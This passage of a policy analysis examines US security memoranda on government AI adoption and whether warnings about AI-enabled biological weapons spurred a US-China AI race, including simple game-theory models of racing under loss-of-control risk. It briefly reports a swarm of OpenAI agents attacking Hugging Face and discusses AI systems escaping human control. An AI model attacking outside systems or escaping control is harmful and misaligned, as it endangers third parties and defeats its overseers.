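Three days later, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced NSM-25. He told the security agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay" and gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing rules. He also told them to close the gap between the models the public could use and those their staff had.

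Trump accused earlier administrations of slowing adoption with bureaucracy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) similarly describes a move from cautious governance to rapid adoption. That exaggerates the contrast a little, since Biden also wanted faster buying and made the same argument about competitors. Trump and Biden differed more over the conditions attached to adoption. Trump cancelled NSM-25 and its "associated guidance" and gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on governing AI in security systems. He kept a general commitment to civil liberties, which EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses as lip service.

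NSPM-11 also requires a great deal of testing, but its public text covers only whether AI systems are secure and do what the agency needs. Under NSM-25, the NNSA had to look for nuclear risks, and several agencies had to plan classified biological tests. Those requirements ended when NSM-25 did, and the public text of NSPM-11 does not replace them. Agencies may have continued the work under their own powers, and a classified annex that Trump ordered, due in early September 2026, could contain similar requirements.

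The White House memorandum NSPM-11 also limits the power of AI companies over the government. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can shut off, weaken or secretly alter a system the armed forces depend on. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

The Pentagon had recently had such a dispute with Anthropic. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after Anthropic tried to stop the government from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. NSPM-11 does not name the company, but a developer that enforced such limits by cutting off access would clearly face consequences under it.

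The government was still interested in Anthropic's models. The newsletter by mattsbiodefense relays press reports from the same week that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, helping it use the company's Mythos model in cyber operations. If those reports are right, the NSA was preparing to hack with an AI model while also being responsible for deciding which models are dangerous enough at hacking to need special treatment.

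The newsletter's author guesses that NSPM-11 was part of a compromise: officials who disliked safety reviews accepted the June order in return for faster military adoption. The timing is consistent with that guess, but the author admits to having no idea what goes on inside the White House. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Chinese analysis from Fudan University, treats the June order and NSPM-11 as parts of a single turn from deregulating the industry to drawing it into national security. The texts of the two documents support this interpretation well, and it does not depend on a secret bargain.

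### Where biology went

The cuts to the White House's biosecurity staff had begun much earlier. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Washington Post's investigation, reports that they went well beyond the team of about 30. The administration closed the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy and a National Security Council unit for health security. It also broke up the parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats.

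NSM-25 had directed Homeland Security to supply the threat information for classified biological tests, and the pandemic office to help write guidance on biological research done by computer. The argument that security agencies have special knowledge is much less persuasive if the people who had that knowledge have left.

Even so, the government continued to work on biological risks. The administration reopened the pandemic office in the spring of 2026, after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Jerusalem Post also mentions a new White House initiative, run with a senior health official, and briefings by OpenAI for the White House and about half a dozen agencies. A White House official called the administration's commitment to AI and biological safety "clear and ongoing" and pointed to the Action Plan. Five months after the June documents, the White House issued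 its stricter policy on DNA screening.

| Document | Testing models for biological weapons risk | Government's own use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| NSM-25 (October 2024) | Unclassified tests by the AI Safety Institute; plans for classified ones | Faster adoption, with banned uses and minimum safeguards |
| CAISI statement (June 2025) | Unclassified evaluations by CAISI | Not addressed |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Evaluations led by CAISI with other agencies | Expects military benefits from leading in AI |
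| Executive order (2 June 2026) | None | Access to frontier models for cyber defence |
| NSPM-11 (5 June 2026) | None in the public text | Most advanced models "without delay" |

The national-security framing of frontier models grew stronger after the change of president. Biological risk became a less prominent reason for it in the White House staff and in the new arrangements for seeing models before release, but remained part of CAISI's mandate and the rules for buying DNA. For the government's testers, biological risk had become one subject among several, and cyber risk was a much higher priority.

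The staffing figures are weaker evidence than the documents because they come from former officials in a newspaper report and count staff rather than results. The White House eventually produced a DNA policy. Having almost no staff to write it could explain the long delay, though the delay may have had other causes.

### Did the weapons warnings lead to adoption?

NSM-25 covers both testing and adoption of AI, but it is poor evidence that hearing about AI's power to make weapons led officials to want it. Biden justified the tests by the danger of misuse and accidents. He justified adoption by competition with other states and by the benefits of earlier technologies, including radar and satellite navigation. He did not mention biological weapons in the part on adoption.

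An earlier document, Biden's 2023 executive order, contained the clause about non-experts and CBRN weapons and also called for the memorandum that became NSM-25. But this again shows only that the two subjects appeared in the same document. A simpler explanation is that models had become much more capable, which would make officials both more afraid of them and more eager to use them, even without warnings about pandemics. Military interest also predates those warnings. In 2012 the Pentagon issued the directive on autonomous weapons that NSPM-11 orders it to update.

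RAND makes a more modest claim of influence. In its commentary on Rocco Casagrande's test tubes, RAND writes that policymakers "have taken note" and cites the Action Plan as an example. The measures it refers to are defensive, so even if Casagrande's briefing led to them, it would not explain why the armed forces wanted the models.

Better evidence would be an official's account, or an early draft, citing the biological threat as a reason for adoption. Testing might also have encouraged adoption indirectly, by giving agencies early access to models and regular contact with the companies. This could have happened at the NSA, although press reports about Mythos do not say how the agency's arrangement with Anthropic began. The most forceful order to adopt AI came in NSPM-11, whose text no longer mentioned biology, and any theory that fear of biological weapons drove adoption has to account for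 that.

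## Whether the warnings advertised AI as strategic power

Fear of biological weapons could have encouraged governments to adopt AI even if no official recorded it as a reason. When a company's chief executive tells senators that AI may soon help people carry out large attacks, he is also telling them that AI will soon be able to do difficult science. While some listeners may want to restrict such a technology, others may decide that their country needs it.

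### How a warning could encourage a race

The argument that the warnings worked as advertising has four steps. Officials hear a warning that AI has a dangerous capability or soon will. They infer that a system able to help with biological weapons must also be useful elsewhere in science and in war. They believe their own side could control such a system and that rivals are close to building one. They conclude that their country must have it first.

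Officials may reject the warning outright, or accept it only about biology. A model's ability to coach a novice is weak evidence by itself that AI would give a government wider power, because the model is mostly repeating what experts know, and governments already employ experts. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a related objection to the idea of a national lead in AI. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories and trained engineers to produce military drones. One country may also have the best model while another uses more AI in its factories and hospitals.

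The belief that rivals are close could also be wrong, and officials who think rivals are years behind have little reason to hurry. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six or seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies so quickly. The current gap is small enough to worry about, but if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have fewer new models and methods to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects the United States to lose less of its lead in a slowdown than many people think.

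Officials who accept all of this still have alternatives to racing, such as regulating developers, keeping advanced chips from rivals or negotiating limits. In 2023 the Biden administration mainly asked for reports, tests and DNA screening. The United States has also renounced biological weapons, so its government did not want the specific ability described in the warnings.

### Tools that obey and systems that escape

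Warnings about misuse may suggest that AI is a source of strategic power more readily than warnings about lost control. A tool that can be misused still does what its user wants, so an official can imagine removing the danger by keeping the tool away from terrorists and hostile states while keeping it for their own country. A system that escaped control would endanger whoever built it, so building it first would be no protection.

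Warnings about lost control and warnings about misuse differ in degree. A system that could escape its developers would have to be very capable, so a warning about lost control also advertises power, perhaps more than a warning about a chatbot with some knowledge of virology. The risk of misuse also gives officials some reason to be cautious about their own side's models, because someone could steal a model and a company in a hurry may neglect its safeguards.

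Bauschard complains that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but, when discussing China, assumes the same systems will remain "obedient instruments" of nation-states. If officials also switch between these views, a warning about lost control will not restrain them much when they make decisions with rivals in mind.

### When belief in power outweighs belief in danger

A warning can push an official toward racing to develop AI or away from it. Suppose an official counts the harm from AI's danger as twice the benefit from its power, and so thinks racing is worthwhile only when their belief in the power is more than twice as strong as their belief in the danger. A warning that strengthens both beliefs would make racing more attractive if it raised the belief in AI's power by more than twice as much as the belief in its danger, and less attractive if it raised it by less than that.

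| | Belief in power | Belief in danger | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 0.2 | 0.05 | 2 − 1 = +1 |
| After it, if the official becomes somewhat worried | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6 − 4 = +2 |
| After it, if the official becomes very worried | 0.6 | 0.4 | 6 − 8 = −2 |

The warning makes the official more worried in both cases, but in one it also strengthens the case for racing. Because the cost is twice the benefit, this happens whenever belief in power rises by more than twice as much as belief in danger. With belief in power at 0.6, a belief in danger of 0.25 would leave the balance at its starting value of +1, and anything above 0.3 would make racing look like a mistake.

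The calculation should include only the danger that racing adds. Suppose the very worried official thinks that half the danger would exist even if the country held back, because a rival would build the same system. Then only 0.2 of the 0.4 counts against racing, and the balance goes from −2 back to +2. This reasoning fits terrorist misuse quite well, because a terrorist can use a model from any country.

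Trump's remarks in September 2026 resemble the case in which belief in AI's power rises but belief in its danger hardly changes. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The remarks do not show whether he took the claim about AI's power from the warnings while rejecting the claim about its danger, or believed in its power for other reasons.

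Game theorists have built more careful versions of this calculation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can each race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control of the AI carries a penalty of C, which can be more than 1. The paper assumes that a country that wins by racing keeps control 85% of the time.

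In an extreme case, racing guarantees victory, while pausing guarantees defeat by a careful rival that never loses control. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C and pausing is worth 1 − W, so racing is better only if W is greater than 0.15 + 0.15C. If losing control is twice as bad as winning is good (C = 2), the winner's advantage, W, must be above 0.45. If it is five times as bad, W must be above 0.9.

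The result changes if the rival is racing too and would lose control just as often. Pausing is then worth 0.85(1 − W) − 0.15C. The cost of losing control is the same whether the country races or pauses, so it cancels, and racing is better if winning has any advantage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which assumes that ruin would cost both countries the same, includes a "cancellation effect" among its core findings.

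Warnings about lost control are therefore most likely to restrain a government that thinks its rival might also hold back. According to The New Indian Express, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models one situation in which the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing. This ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse, but not when its chips are cut off. If that is right, it matters a great deal whether officials in Beijing believe the warnings.

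Neither model tests whether warnings change anyone's beliefs. They start from what each side believes and work out what it would do.

### National advantage in the 2023 testimony

Amodei's written testimony to senators explicitly linked AI to strategic power. Immediately after his forecast about the misuse of biology, he wrote that the same rapid growth in scientific and engineering skills "could also change the balance of power between nations."

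His first recommendation was about national advantage too. He told the senators that the United States "must secure the AI supply chain", from the machines that make chips to the models on companies' servers, both to maintain its lead and to keep the technology away from bad actors. He also gave three reasons why a company so worried about AI would build it at all. One was that if the United States gave the technology up, it would hand its power to adversaries who did not share American values.

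But Amodei wanted the lead partly so that the country could be careful. He argued that controlling the supply chain would give it "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without losing its position. He accepted that those standards might cause a "substantial slowdown" in AI development and that this "may be a necessary outcome". Taken as a whole, the argument he gave senators was for slowing down from a position of strength rather than for racing.

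Amodei's spoken opening statement was less balanced than the written text. In the version transcribed by Hendrix (2023) in *Transcript*, he left out both the line about the balance of power and the passage accepting a slowdown. He kept the recommendation to maintain the American lead and warned against ceding it "to adversaries", a phrase that is not in the corresponding written sentence.

The senators' opening remarks suggest that they took the warnings to be mostly about danger. Richard Blumenthal, who had read the testimony in advance, said that it reinforced people's nightmares about AI and responded by proposing licences, independent tests and a new regulatory agency. Josh Hawley listed national security among his priorities but talked mainly about the power of large companies. Amy Klobuchar wanted an American approach to guardrails so that the country would not have to defer to the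 rest of the world. None of the three called for a race to build more powerful AI. Reuters also emphasised alarm in its report on the hearing.

Opening remarks at one hearing are weak evidence of what officials thought later, but they show that the people Amodei addressed in his best-known warning first responded by proposing to regulate AI companies.

### Amodei's essays of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to American models in some respects and cost less. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made controls on chip exports "even more existentially important". His argument was about national power. If China could get millions of advanced chips, he expected a "bipolar world" in which China might put more of its talent and money into military uses of AI and take a commanding lead. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export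 Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes this passage.

Amodei thought that if China could not get the chips, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. His argument gives officials who want to race a clear reason to do so. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes the passage and is unenthusiastic about either future.

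His company, Anthropic, made similar arguments. In a statement on the Paris AI summit, it listed the need for democracies to keep the lead in AI alongside the technology's risks. In a later comparison of two scenarios for 2028, it recommended tighter chip controls and faster adoption of AI by democracies, so that they could secure a "commanding lead". These public statements make the signalling argument harder to test. A developer that openly tells governments to adopt AI faster and stay ahead of China has no need to send that message indirectly through a warning about pandemics, and an official who acts on the message could have got it from either source.

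Amodei again wrote about AI's danger and power together in January 2026, in an essay of about 20,000 words. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) covers the misuse of biological and cyber weapons by small groups, as well as misuse by large actors, who might use AI to impose totalitarian rule. Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was much closer to real danger than in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He described this power as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains as machines that could produce anything from videos to biological agents or weapons systems.

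That image could easily make a defence ministry want one. But the essay proposes legal limits on surveillance with AI as well as export controls, so Amodei was not simply telling governments that AI would be safe in their hands. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, The Decoder's review of his next major essay, from June 2026, similarly finds that he treats the state as both a protector and a possible source of tyranny.

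In September 2026, Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. The essay lists biological weapons among the risks, but its main argument is about losing control of AI.

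Amodei also wrote in 2026 that slowing AI down had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling them. That fits poorly with his 2023 Senate testimony that a substantial slowdown might be necessary. The two statements can be partly reconciled, since he told the Senate that a slowdown might be a side effect of safety tests, and what he later rejected was a pause for its own sake. But his explanation covers only research on control. He had also told the senators that a serious biological danger might be two to three years away, and the country could have used extra time to measure uplift and make DNA screening compulsory.

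Amodei insisted that the United States keep its lead even while he asked for a slowdown. Bauschard quotes him agreeing with Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger", partly because China could then dominate democracies militarily. In Bauschard's account, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. This repeats the 2023 idea of "breathing room", in which the leading country can use its lead as time to work on safety.

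The reference to Bessent also shows that officials' views of AI can shape how warnings are presented. Bessent already believed AI was strategically important, and a company executive cited him to win support for caution. In such cases, the language of national power may be a way to get officials to listen to a warning, rather than something they learned from it.

In the September essay, Amodei also proposed seeking agreements with China at four levels of ambition. According to The New Indian Express, they run from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Biological weapons might encourage a race, but they could also be the easiest danger for the two countries to discuss, because an epidemic would threaten both.

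Chinese state media were not receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times* describing the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a grave danger. He would rather begin with what both sides stand to lose. His criticism seems fair as a point about diplomacy, but Amodei was also trying to persuade Americans who would reject any plan that let China overtake them.

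By November, Amodei was proposing legislation with "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason was that authoritarian states must not build it first. He also wrote that whether anyone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards. This again presents biological misuse as a danger that careful developers can manage, which gives them a reason to continue.

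### Al-Zawahiri's message about enemy warnings

The clearest precedent for a warning that attracted the wrong people comes from al-Qaeda. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to a senior commander, Muhammad Atif, about a book on biological and chemical weapons. He said that despite the weapons' extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to ..." by repeatedly worrying in public that such weapons were easy to make.

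*Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, 2010) reproduces the message. The message was on a computer from Kabul, and The Wall Street Journal reported on the computer's files in December 2001. Al-Zawahiri and Atif started a weapons programme in May 1999, within weeks of the message, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this danger an attention hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011), a study of the harm that true information can do when people spread it. An attention hazard is the risk that someone creates merely by drawing attention to a powerful idea, even if the idea is already public. Bostrom also points out that a demonstration can show others that something is possible without giving them any instructions. In 1945, for example, the world learned that nuclear weapons were possible.

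Al-Zawahiri's message is unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard, because a member of the audience describes the effect himself. But it is one man's explanation, in a message to a colleague he may have wanted to persuade. His claim that al-Qaeda had been unaware of these weapons is hard to take literally. Iraq's secret biological programme and Aum Shinrikyo's attempts both became public in 1995 and helped cause the Western worries he mentions, so al-Qaeda could have learned about the weapons from the same events. Bin Laden also called acquiring such weapons a religious duty, so the group had a motive of its own.

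The small budget suggests that the warnings gave al-Qaeda an interest in biological weapons without giving it much ability to make them. The claim that the weapons were easy to make is what caught al-Zawahiri's attention. On that evidence, a statement that AI has "collapsed the barriers" is more likely to attract terrorists than Amodei's written remark that models helped "incompletely and unreliably", which is also more accurate.

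The message is much weaker evidence about governments. Al-Qaeda was a small group considering a kind of weapon that was new to it. The United States was already funding military AI when the warnings began, and its officials could read technical reports and question the companies directly. An attention hazard can exist for governments too, but showing that would require evidence about governments.

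### Other reasons to race

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and Jason Matheny gave his first testimony of 2023 on 28 February. The United States was therefore trying to stay ahead of China in AI before anyone warned Congress that chatbots could help build biological weapons. When Amodei recommended securing the supply chain, he acknowledged that governments had begun to do it.

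The idea of an AI race goes back further. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing one to 2017, when China's government announced its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg argued against restrictions on facial recognition by pointing to competition from China. The following year, the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited Chinese ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

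Transformer also reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. If these are fiscal years, as such figures usually are, the White House sent Congress the 2024 request in March 2023, four months before Amodei testified. Most of the planning behind that increase must have come before the warnings.

Some of the strongest calls for a race came from people who opposed the warnings or had other commercial interests. In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese dominance. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI war". Transformer bases much of its account on a forthcoming paper about how companies promoted the idea of a race, and it is critical of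 the companies. But the dates and public statements do not depend on its interpretation.

ChatGPT probably did more than any testimony to convince people that AI was powerful. Officials could try it, and its commercial success gave the United States a new industry to protect. At the July 2023 hearing, Yoshua Bengio told senators that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many other researchers. He said they had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away but, because of what these systems could do, now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades.

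DeepSeek later had a similar effect on beliefs about rivals. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) describes American policy swinging from extreme confidence to self-doubt within one week in January 2025. The week began with the Commerce Department publishing a plan to control the worldwide spread of advanced AI and ended with DeepSeek releasing its R1 model. A rival's working product is much better evidence that the rival is close than a speech about the danger of falling behind.

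Even without the warnings, these causes are enough to explain why the United States was racing. The warnings could still have sped up the race, or given officials who already wanted AI a more urgent argument for it. Because the warnings followed ChatGPT by only a few months, their effect is very hard to separate from ChatGPT's.

### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Critics have long suspected that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to advertise them. The suspicion grew in 2026 as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei asked the industry to slow down while his company was ahead of its competitors, reporting profits and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Quartz similarly says that *The Adolescence of Technology* reads in part as a "positioning statement".

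The suspicion covers two motives, which would call for different warnings. One is to impress customers and investors, which a company can do by describing its product as enormously powerful. The other is to limit competition through rules that the company can afford to follow and smaller firms cannot. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Export controls could serve a similar purpose, since they weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors whether or not they help national security.

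Amodei's defenders find this too cynical. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha sees him as someone who feels obliged to describe what he expects and concedes where he could be wrong. Amodei writes that Anthropic has kept informing the public about risks even when critics accused it of hype or of trying to capture its regulators. He also points out that he was working on AI's dangers by 2016, long before he had Anthropic to promote.

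His record reasonably answers the claim that he invented the worry for commercial reasons, but the warnings may still have helped the business. A warning that hurt the business would be better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic has restricted some legitimate biology research on its models, and it quarrelled with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Both probably lost it customers. It has also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. Outsiders cannot easily compare what the company gives up with what it earns from a reputation for caution.

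The charge also does not fit many of the people who gave the warnings. Matheny, Bengio and the MIT researchers did not sell language models, so they had no interest in impressing a model developer's customers, though they could have had other interests, such as research funding.

The motives behind the warnings do not settle whether they encouraged a race. A warning, sincere or cynical, could persuade a general that his country needs AI or persuade a senator to regulate it. Motives also do not settle whether the biological danger is real. The trials with comparison groups provide evidence on that question, regardless of a company's plans to sell shares.

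### What would show that warnings caused racing

The most direct evidence would be an official's statement that a warning about biological weapons was a reason to acquire AI, not only to test it. Investigators could also check whether agencies that received private briefings in 2023 bought AI sooner than similar agencies that were not briefed. That comparison could mislead, because companies may have chosen to brief the agencies that were already most interested.

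The testimony, essays and presidential documents discussed above contain no such statement. They leave open what officials said to each other in private.

An experiment could at least test whether the mechanism works. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of three texts. All three would describe the same AI capability, and two would add a warning, one about misuse and one about loss of control. Readers would rate AI's power and danger, and say whether their country should race, regulate or negotiate. Describing the same capability to everyone would separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the technology, which is impossible with the events of 2023.

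Such an experiment would need just under 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for racing from 50% to 60%, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Researchers could easily recruit that many members of the public, but not that many officials, and most officials have already heard the warnings.

Falcucci's letter cites a fairly relevant study, which found that describing an adversary negatively makes the public more resistant to cooperating with it against a shared threat. This finding applies to the hostile language around some of the warnings, such as Amodei's passages on China, but the study did not test the warnings about weapons themselves. As Falcucci acknowledges, it also examined the attitudes of the public, not those of the political leaders who make the decisions.
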